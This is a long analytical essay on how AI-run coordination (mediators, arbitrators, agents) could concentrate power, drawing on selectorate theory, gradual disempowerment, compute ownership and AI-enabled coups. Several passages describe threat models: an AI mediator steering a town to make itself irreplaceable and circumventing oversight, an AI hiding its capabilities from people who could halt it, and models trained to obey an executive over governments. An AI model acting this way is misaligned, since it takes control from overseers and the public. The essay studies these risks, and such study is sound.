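# Power concentration when AI coordinates society, and proposals for distributing authority

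## What it means for AI to coordinate a society, and for power to concentrate

Large societies depend on people whose work is to help others act together. Traders and planners allocate goods, lawyers and diplomats negotiate, courts and arbitrators settle disputes, inspectors check that firms keep their agreements, and officials and managers run organisations. These are coordination functions, and AI systems have begun to do some of the work. Some writers expect this change to leave the important decisions to a handful of people or to an AI system. Others expect it to strengthen ordinary citizens, who could organise as cheaply as a large company does today.

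Most of these systems are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with limited supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how agents work as a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action, the model receives the result, and the cycle repeats. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for, such as a single resident, a company, a ministry or a whole neighbourhood.

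### A factory and its neighbours

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a factory that wants to raise its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' AI agents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for the whole group. The residents could hardly do this themselves because of transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, striking a deal and enforcing it.

Now suppose the two sides also use a neutral AI mediator, of the kind that the research organisation Forethought proposed in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). Each resident's agent estimates the least its household would accept, given circumstances such as a child with asthma, and sends the figure to the mediator in confidence. The factory's agent sends the most the factory would pay. The mediator looks for a settlement that suits both sides, and the agents take it to the residents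 and the factory for approval. The extra output is worth, say, $5 million to the factory, and the residents would together accept $3 million.

Either side can refuse a deal, so both hold some power, but the law determines how much a refusal is worth. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them at least $3 million to emit. If the factory has a right to emit, the residents would have to offer it more than $5 million to stop, which is more than clean air is worth to them. So the factory emits under either rule, but it pays the residents only under the first. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that this choice can affect emissions, because someone poor who needs cash may sell a right for little. The state therefore holds power before the bargaining starts, and it holds more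 afterwards because the contract means little unless a court will enforce it.

The mediator's operator has a less visible kind of power. Where the residents hold the right, any payment between $3 million and $5 million leaves both sides better off, and the mediator, which has both confidential figures, picks the amount. Its training therefore determines how the two sides split a $2 million gain. A mediator that always settled near the bottom of the range would still look successful, because every deal would close and every party would gain something.

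If the residents' agents, the factory's agent and the mediator all run on one company's model, a slant in that model affects all of them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by a careers-advice organisation, warns that AI advisers may come to favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought about how training might skew them. Krier expects competition to correct this, because switching will be so easy that users will abandon an agent that serves them badly.

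That answer depends on users noticing when an agent serves them poorly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents made 186 deals to trade real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two parallel trial runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. People with the weaker model sold for less and paid more, yet they rated their deals just as fair. The gap came from unequal ability rather than disloyalty, and the participants were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls. Still, people who have no complaint about their agent have no reason to leave it.

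### The coordination functions

Forethought sketches six functions that near-term AI could perform, and the table gives Forethought's view of each. "Matchmaking" in the table means what Forethought calls background networking.

| Function | What the AI system would do | Feasible now | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they disagree, redraft proposals until they have broad backing | Most of it; a 2024 research system, the Habermas Machine, did a version | Robustness against participants who lie or slip the system hidden instructions |
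| Negotiation | Represent each party and search for a deal through a neutral mediator | Low-stakes bargains | Security for high stakes; agents that serve a principal's real interests instead of flattering them |
| Arbitration | Read the contract, gather evidence, question the parties, give a reasoned decision | Basic versions of these steps | Verifiable neutrality; sound handling of conflicting evidence about physical events |
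| Matchmaking | Search private profiles for people who would gain from meeting | The core technology | A way to stop surveillance of the profiles without sheltering criminal collusion |
| Transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Decent reliability where the institution cooperates | Very few false alarms; resistance to doctored records; often, new legal powers |
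| Confidential monitoring | Inspect one party's secret data and tell another only whether the deal is holding | Perhaps early uses in legal, financial and supply-chain audits | Proof that the auditor is unbiased, leaks nothing and is not looking at a staged environment |

Models are improving quickly, and better ones will shorten the last column. They should raise fewer false alarms and weigh evidence better. Security and neutrality are harder to achieve through better models, because users also need evidence that a system is secure and neutral. An operator who can read both sides' figures or secretly retrain an AI mediator still controls it, however capable it is. For verification, Forethought suggests transparent code, cryptographic protection, and hardware that can prove which program it is running. It also warns that such confidential tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings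 or plot coups.

The list leaves out allocation and administration, two functions that matter a good deal for power. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling allocation partly through auctions among agents. Administration is the daily running of an organisation. 80,000 Hours includes a fictional scenario in which a government council keeps its formal votes while two companies' AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that reaches the other members. The companies' executives get the decisions they want without seizing the council.

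AI already drafts awards in some arbitrations. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, provided both parties opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the association's guide for users, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the system summarises each side's submissions and the parties confirm the summaries. The system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much the human changed. The association reports that in early testing the system saved 20 to 25 per cent of the time and at least 35 per cent of the cost.

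A court in Québec has since annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* recounts how he had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars as too late. The court found that an AI system had invented the case law and scholarship at the centre of his reasoning. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, reasoning that people who pick an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. The court did not forbid AI assistance, and it said that minor errors would not have invalidated the award. A state court could act as a check in this case, but only because one party had the means to challenge the award and the fabrications were easy to prove. An AI mediator that skewed every settlement by a few per cent would leave no such evidence.

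### Power, authority and concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt the definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship could "carry out his own will despite resistance". Their wording also covers cases in which nobody resists, such as the factory town, where the mediator's operator meets no opposition because no one can see what there is to oppose.

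Authority is narrower than power. A participant has authority when a system's rules or permissions grant it the power to act or decide. The mediator in the factory case has authority to propose a settlement but not to impose one, and the model's developer has no authority in the matter. Both may still have considerable power. A design that formally divides authority can therefore leave the distribution of power unchanged.

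Power is concentrated when a small group, or one AI system, makes the important decisions without effective checks. By that standard, today's world is unequal, but power is not concentrated. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent. Even a successful coup in a powerful state would not be enough by itself to concentrate power in this sense, since no single institution now makes all the important decisions.

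Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether through better models, more computing hardware, or AI combined with an existing advantage such as a security service. Second, the actor must use that power to severely disempower most people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know. Third, the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A mediation company that biases one town's pollution deals meets none of these conditions in full. If every town, ministry and court came to depend on that company, and no alternative remained, the third condition would be closer to being met.

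The definition depends mainly on entrenchment, which is reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone is not enough to establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe needs to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. It also argues that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe, because widely distributed capabilities may be hard to monitor and govern.

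### Who ends up holding the power

When people lose power to AI-run coordination, a few other people may gain it. In this outcome the AI works as its owners intend. For example, the mediation company's AI favours industrial clients because the company's owner told it to.

An AI system may instead gain power for itself. For example, the mediator might steer the town, against its operator's wishes, towards arrangements that make the mediator hard to replace. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in calling this active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. The paper focuses on systems that seek power because recovery is harder when a system resists correction than when it only behaves unpredictably.

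People could also lose power without anyone in particular gaining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concludes that humans could be gradually disempowered without a sudden advance in AI or a deliberate act by any AI system, simply because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives.

The term refers to a slow erosion of human influence over the systems that run a society. In the factory town, each household delegates decisions to AI because its neighbours have, and the factory does so because its competitors have. After some years, millions of automated trades determine the level of pollution, and no official, firm or agent can explain or change it. The International AI Safety Report calls this pattern passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to hand over decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss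 of Control* (2026) likewise stresses that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

These outcomes overlap. 80,000 Hours treats gradual disempowerment as one way AI systems could come to hold power, and adds that the same process could disempower most people while leaving a few in charge. One way to distinguish the cases is to apply the definition of power and look for an actor that secures the outcomes it favours. If thousands of agents with different principals each control a small part of the result, there may be no such actor. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration requires one, so it excludes this case, however little say people have left. The difference matters in practice because a law that restrains a system's owner does little when no owner controls the outcome.

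### Where the question comes from

Economists debated an early version of this question when they argued about central planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state without market prices could not work out how to use its resources. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, and Friedrich Hayek answered that planners lack the local knowledge needed for good decisions. The factory case draws on Ronald Coase's later argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle privately, without regulation, if bargaining costs were low. These costs were usually high, which gave governments a reason to step in. Krier proposes that AI agents could remove much of that reason by lowering them.

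The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing about humanity's long-term future, uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI system, so the term does not imply that it governs well or badly.

In polycentric governance, by contrast, several largely independent decision-making centres coexist, compete and sometimes cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the idea prominent through her studies of communities that manage fisheries and forests by their own local rules. These communities usually also live under a national government, so polycentric governance can exist within a state.

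By 2025 and 2026, these older arguments could be applied to working agents. Tomašev and colleagues described an emerging economy in which agents trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. They expect it to arise by accident and with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. They argue that no single actor can raise those barriers, because their strength depends on everyone's choices together. *The Coasean Singularity?* treats agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for human principals, and predicts that transaction costs will fall dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisioned many agents, each with its own objectives and its principal's private information, as the alternative to one all-powerful AI.

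Reid and colleagues caution that the ability to govern AI agents depends on who runs them. An organisation that runs every agent can change or stop any of them. Organisations that share a platform each depend on rules they have agreed with the others. The open internet has no central authority. Any governance that emerges there comes from many centres of authority, and no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks that Reid and colleagues identify.

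## How automation removes the people whose cooperation limits power

Power can concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. Rulers and business owners have usually had to share power because they needed large numbers of people to work, administer, fight and pay tax, and those people could refuse. Once AI systems do the same work, rulers and owners lose much less when people refuse.

Near the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, needed around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants to watch a country of about 16 million, or one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. The economist Lionel Page (2026) gives these figures in *AI and democracy* and points out that AI would let a state assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

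Large projects also depend on many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours notes that anyone running something this large has to convince the workers that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable, and that a small group with an AI workforce could skip this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the point to dictators, who rely on supporters who can abandon them to administer the state and prevent uprisings. Automating these jobs removes the same people whether someone does it to seize power or a ministry does it only to save money.

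### What loyalty costs a ruler

Selectorate theory, a model from political science, quantifies this dependence. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The winning coalition is the group whose support keeps a leader in office, and the selectorate is everyone with some chance of joining that coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was nearly every citizen but the coalition was small, so the leadership could easily replace a disloyal coalition member.

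Suppose a ruler has 100 units of revenue to hand out. If the ruler needs 50 supporters, each can be paid 2, and if the ruler needs only 5, each can be paid 20. A challenger with the same revenue could also promise 20, but a supporter who defects may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. The ruler can therefore keep the 5 supporters loyal for less than 20 each.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, calculates this by assuming that the challenger draws a coalition at random from the selectorate. With a selectorate of 100, a defector has a 50 per cent chance of getting 2 units in the first state and a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 in the second. Defecting is worth 1 unit on average in both, so either ruler can keep a supporter by paying slightly more than 1. The first ruler therefore pays about 50 units for 50 supporters, and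 the second pays about 5 for five. In general, a ruler with revenue R, a coalition of W and a selectorate of S pays (W/S) × R to hold power.

The size of the coalition also affects what everyone else gets. Suppose the country has 1,000 citizens, and a water system would cost 30 units and be worth 1 unit to each of them. The ruler with 50 supporters builds it, because 30 units in cash would give each supporter only 0.6. The ruler with 5 supporters gives each of them 6 units in cash instead. The challenger can now promise the water system as well, which makes defection worth 1.7 units and raises the amount the ruler must pay supporters to keep them loyal in both states.

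| | Ruler needs 50 supporters | Ruler needs 5 supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most the ruler could pay each | 2 | 20 |
| Defector's chance of a place with the challenger | 50% | 5% |
| Cost of holding power, cash only | 50 | 5 |
| Does the ruler build the water system? | Yes | No |
| Cost of holding power when the system is an option | 65 | 8.5 |
| Left over for the ruler | 35 | 91.5 |

Automation that replaces officials and soldiers moves a ruler towards the right-hand column if the selectorate stays large, but it may shrink. If only ten people can run an automated army and the ruler needs five of them, a defector has an even chance of a place with the challenger, and the ruler must pay the five a total of 50 units. They would be rich and hard to discipline. The other 990 citizens would still have no water, since neither the ruler nor a challenger gains by spending 30 units on something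 worth 1 unit to each of ten people. This is closer to a military junta than to a one-man dictatorship, and most of the population does badly under both.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* doubts that the model's two concepts are much use in authoritarian states where no working institutions govern the succession, and objects to how the theory's proponents measure them. Coalition size is hard to measure. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues scored Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew at 0.75 for coalition size and only 0.40 for democracy, and conceded that the higher figure might overstate how broadly based the government was. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built another measure and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type. All of this work concerns states run by people, so we can infer from it which way a ruler's incentives would shift, but not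 how many people an automated government would still need.

### Networkers and caretakers

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) gives his view on which people organisations will stop needing. He starts with two groups of workers that the covid-19 pandemic separated. "Networkers" could work from home, receiving text, data and images over the internet, applying their knowledge, and sending out new material to guide others in the organisation. "Caretakers" had to look after local matters in person. Networkers held many of the well-paid jobs that guide decisions in large organisations.

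Myerson writes that, among earlier inventions, motors replaced human muscle, while electric circuits made human brains more useful by carrying information over long distances. During the twentieth century, a growing share of humanity processed information for large organisations. Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

AI could reverse the trend because it substitutes for human intelligence. Developers can train a model on examples of how experts respond to digital information, so in principle it could take over any job that someone does remotely. Administration would then cost less in wages, displaced networkers would move towards caretaking, and fewer people would direct larger organisations. Brynjolfsson (2022) had similarly argued that workers in general lose both economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes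 for them.

Myerson also expects people to invest less in their own education if employers pay less for intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that this can begin before machines can do the work well enough. A student who expects AI to do accountancy in ten years has little reason to train as an accountant now, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate.

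Two steps in Myerson's argument are weaker than the rest. He suggests a possible connection between office work and democracy but does not test it. Also, cheaper administration need not produce bigger organisations, because it helps small ones too. One person with good AI tools can now handle contracts, accounts and logistics that used to take several departments. However, big organisations have often left decisions to local managers because head office could not absorb what those managers knew. An AI system that records and processes local knowledge weakens that reason for delegating.

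Caretakers would keep some power to refuse, since data centres need electricians, who can strike. But their bargaining position is strong only if the employer cannot easily replace them, and displaced networkers looking for work would make replacing them easier. Myerson proposes strengthening local political institutions as a remedy.

### How a loss in one place causes losses elsewhere

Myerson writes mainly about jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* covers the economy, culture and the state, and distinguishes two kinds of human control over each. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They have implicit control because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. According to the paper, implicit control may be more important, and it is harder to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

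People's power in the economy rests on wages. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to spend because firms need their work, and that spending gives firms a reason to make what people want. Workers replaced by AI lose the ability to strike and much of their ability to buy.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material could keep such an ideology going after it had stopped benefiting anyone.

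States need people for revenue, force and law. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers. Soldiers and police come from the population and sometimes disobey orders to act against it. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to weaken all of these ties, through taxes on AI profits, automated surveillance and weapons, and laws that grow too complex for people to follow without AI help. AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders might make up for some of the lost human refusals.

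When one institution tries to correct another's failure, it can create new forms of dependence. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support the unemployed. People can afford food again, but they now depend on the state for their income, and the state depends on the companies for its revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this shifting the burden. The companies can also use their profits to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Automation also gets harder to reverse with time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that agencies which automate their work may lose the staff who understood it, making the decision expensive to reverse even when the system performs badly.

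Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to ask how much dependence is enough. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help, and γ the loss that people could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

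x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose people need 20 per cent of resources and cannot inflict any loss on the AI. If the AI keeps 70 per cent of its productivity without them, their cooperation is worth 30 per cent, and a deal that meets their needs is possible. If it keeps 85 per cent, their cooperation is worth 15 per cent, and they would need to be able to inflict a loss of more than 5 per cent to make such a deal possible. Even then, the deal may not happen, because an AI with much more bargaining power can hold out for a better one. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni applies the same reasoning to the people who control it, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else.

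Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. This might not hold if new tasks for people keep appearing. Full independence would also require robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing hardware.

### Votes, property and resistance

One objection to this argument comes from selectorate theory itself. In a democracy the winning coalition consists of voters, so a government that automates its tax office still needs as many votes as before. People would also keep their property. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that humans could live on income from what they own as long as everyone, including AI, accepts the same law.

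Property helps only the people who own it. 80,000 Hours expects automation to move income from workers to the owners of capital, and people who own nothing but their ability to work would lose the most. Mohseni replies to Hanson that somebody must enforce the law. If people can no longer impose serious consequences on lawbreakers, they depend on the goodwill of whoever enforces the law.

Votes are a better safeguard, but leaders in a country with many voters can still depend on a small coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe Indian constituencies where a local patron delivered a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy the patrons and could neglect the voters. Control over what people read and hear might have a similar effect. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and are unsure which policies they will want next. In the model, a single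 elite benefits from keeping the public almost evenly split, because a small push can then produce a majority for either side. Cheaper AI persuasion brings about that split faster. With two competing elites, the side that already has a majority may prefer consensus. The danger to voters therefore depends a good deal on whether elites compete to persuade them.

An election removes a leader only if officials and soldiers act on the result. Today, a president who loses and refuses to leave needs people willing to cooperate. Voters would have less protection if the president's staff and guards were machines that obeyed whoever held the office.

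AI can also strengthen citizens. Page describes an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI models to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, but only by about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches. He also describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, which made checking claims much less work. But exposure only hurts politicians if it can lead to consequences such as losing an election or being prosecuted.

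*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because the technology crosses borders easily and exposes them to hackers and hostile AI agents. Even if that is right, fear of foreign hackers does not make a government need its own citizens. Governments also buy AI in response to unrest. Page cites a study of official purchases in China, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology.

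Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as people organising, changing their minds and fighting over new technology. As a result, he thinks, the paper describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

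This criticism of the paper is fair as applied to its forecast, but it weakens the mechanism less. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance and argues that firms and states that hold back will lose to those that do not. This explains why resistance is difficult, but does not show that it must fail. The mechanism implies that resistance works best early, while a general strike can still stop the economy. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, a commitment to treat people well later is worth most if they secure it while they can still halt the development of more independent AI. They may not know when that moment has come, because an AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to hide its capabilities.

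An AI that needed nothing from people could still make them poorer, without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy or raw materials. Some people doubt that the powerful would do harm once they needed nothing from everyone else. Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they have, but that would have to include these resources.

### The comparison with oil states

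The worked example assumed that the ruler would receive 100 units whatever happened to the citizens. In most countries, a government that let the water supply fail would soon collect less tax, so even a ruler with five supporters would have some reason to build the system. The exceptions are rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites them as an example of what happens when a government no longer needs its taxpayers. Citizens take less part in politics, and the state can spend its income on keeping elites and the army loyal.

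Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on jobs, services and subsidies for their citizens while giving them little say in government. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, therefore overstates its comparison when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. The two Gulf states are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will become poor.

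The analogy is also imperfect because oil states still recruit human soldiers, police and officials, so an automated state could depend on its people less than any of them does. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive large outside revenues, though Norway still taxes its workers and needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not test which of these cases an AI-funded democracy would resemble. A tax on AI would itself give the state an income that did not depend on its citizens' work. Myerson also suggests such a tax, to pay for education. It might be good policy for that reason without restoring the old link between taxpayers and their government.

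### Evidence from work that AI already does

Figures on AI in administration mostly measure saved labour. The American Arbitration Association, for instance, reports how much time and money its AI arbitrator saves. A human still has to issue each award and can refuse to, but fewer people may be issuing them. If arbitrators spent a quarter less time on each case, three could handle the caseload of four.

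Similarly, the share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show who can stop a release. An engineer who must approve every change has a veto even if she writes no code, while engineers who write code for an automated release system may have no veto, however many of them there are. To test whether automation removes people who can limit power, researchers would need to count the people whose refusal can still block a decision and see whether that number falls as AI does more of the work.

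The century of stable labour share suggests that the economy still depended on workers when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. It is weak evidence about the future, because in one possible path the paper describes, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital, as well as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Mohseni would also track how much AI still depends on people for the labour, chips and electricity it needs. In the model, people are in a stronger position with a very capable AI that depends on them than with a less capable one that does not.

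## How a few companies or officials could come to control the coordinating systems

Officials can limit the power of the people who give them orders by refusing to carry those orders out. Once an AI system does an official's job, that limit depends on how the developer trained the system, what instructions its operator wrote, and who can change the training or instructions.

Suppose a small local firm runs the mediator in the factory town. The firm probably rents its model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which rents most of its chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The firm writes the mediator's instructions, but the developer can retrain the model and so change every mediator, arbitrator and household agent that runs on it. The cloud company can refuse to run the model, and a government with authority over the developer and the cloud company may be able to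 give them orders.

These are different kinds of power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says it always depends on whose control we mean and at what level. The cloud company can stop the mediator but can't easily make it favour the factory. The developer can make it do so, and the local firm might never find out. Someone who wanted to steer thousands of towns' bargains would therefore gain most from controlling a popular model, which only people with a great many chips can build.

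### Who has the chips and the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is based on the chips' rated speeds and leaves out some owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

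The companies that build the leading models hold less computing power than this suggests. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (million H100s) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Almost all rented |
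| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), five frontier labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose what people see on social media. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in compute use is well within the margin of error.

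A few companies could come to control most of the world's computing power within a few years. Epoch gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of it between them and grow a third faster than everyone else. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

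The two companies may run short of money before they get that far. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch calculates that if the leading developers used up the spare capacity and still wanted to quadruple their computing power every year, total spending would have to more than double annually. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

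Renting chips also makes rivals depend on each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI can now put pressure on Anthropic by threatening its supply of chips, although xAI would lose the rent if it cut off that supply.

The models are close in quality. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models released by May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. Scores have risen since, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. But for most of the year, a customer who distrusted one company could switch to another with little loss of quality.

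Customers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. In the first five months of 2026, the best of these trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag is longer in hacking: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

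If the factory town had a dispute with its mediator's developer, it could switch to an open-weight model about as good as the best model from a few months earlier, which would be good enough to negotiate a pollution deal. The town would still need to rent chips, find an operator it trusted, and hope that the open model's developer had not trained its own bias into the model.

### How a lead of a few months could grow

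All of these comparisons measure distance in months. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, but argues that a gap of that size will mean something very different if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and research goes ten times faster once a company has an AI system that can do most of it. A builds such a system first. In the three months before B has its own, A makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. Both companies then move at the new speed, so B stays three months behind, but the gap in capability now equals thirty months of progress at the old pace instead of three. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 29 months apart, and they score 126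 and 150 on Epoch's index.

The same multiplication applies to open-weight models. If their developers also reached the faster pace late, a four-month lag would grow to forty months, and the town's fallback would be a much weaker system than the one it wanted to leave.

The gap opens because only A has the new system. If A sold it to everyone on the first day, B could speed up immediately too. B would still have to make up three months of progress at the old pace, but at the new pace it would reach A's starting point in about nine days. So the argument depends both on how much the model speeds up research and on how long a company can use it internally before others get it.

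The companies' reports differ on how much AI has sped up their research so far. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to the news site Decrypt, the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains.

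If AI did its 26 per cent of the work at Anthropic instantly, and people did the other 74 per cent at the same speed as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A three-month lead would then be worth about four months at the old speed. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. This rough calculation leaves out the help that AI gives people with their own share, which would raise the speed, and the limited supply of chips for experiments, which would lower it. It gives no reason to think that today's leader is already pulling away. But AI's share of the work there grew from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so the result could soon change.

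Cotra is most concerned with what a company could do once it was far ahead. Police forces, armies and financial auditors will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI systems. If one company's models are much better than everyone else's, no other system can defend against them, so the state has to rely on that company for protection. The company could train those models to follow its chief executive instead of the government that bought them. It could also keep its models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months at the critical moment would have vastly more powerful AI than its rivals, but says this depends heavily on how fast the change comes.

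In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch replies that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part. This would shift power from the companies to officials, giving the executive branch a great deal of control over what developers train models to do and when they release them.

### How AI could replace a coup leader's accomplices

Either group might use that power to take over the state. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a company's leaders, a head of state or military officers could do so with very little human help. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Someone who controlled only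 part of an automated army might therefore succeed.

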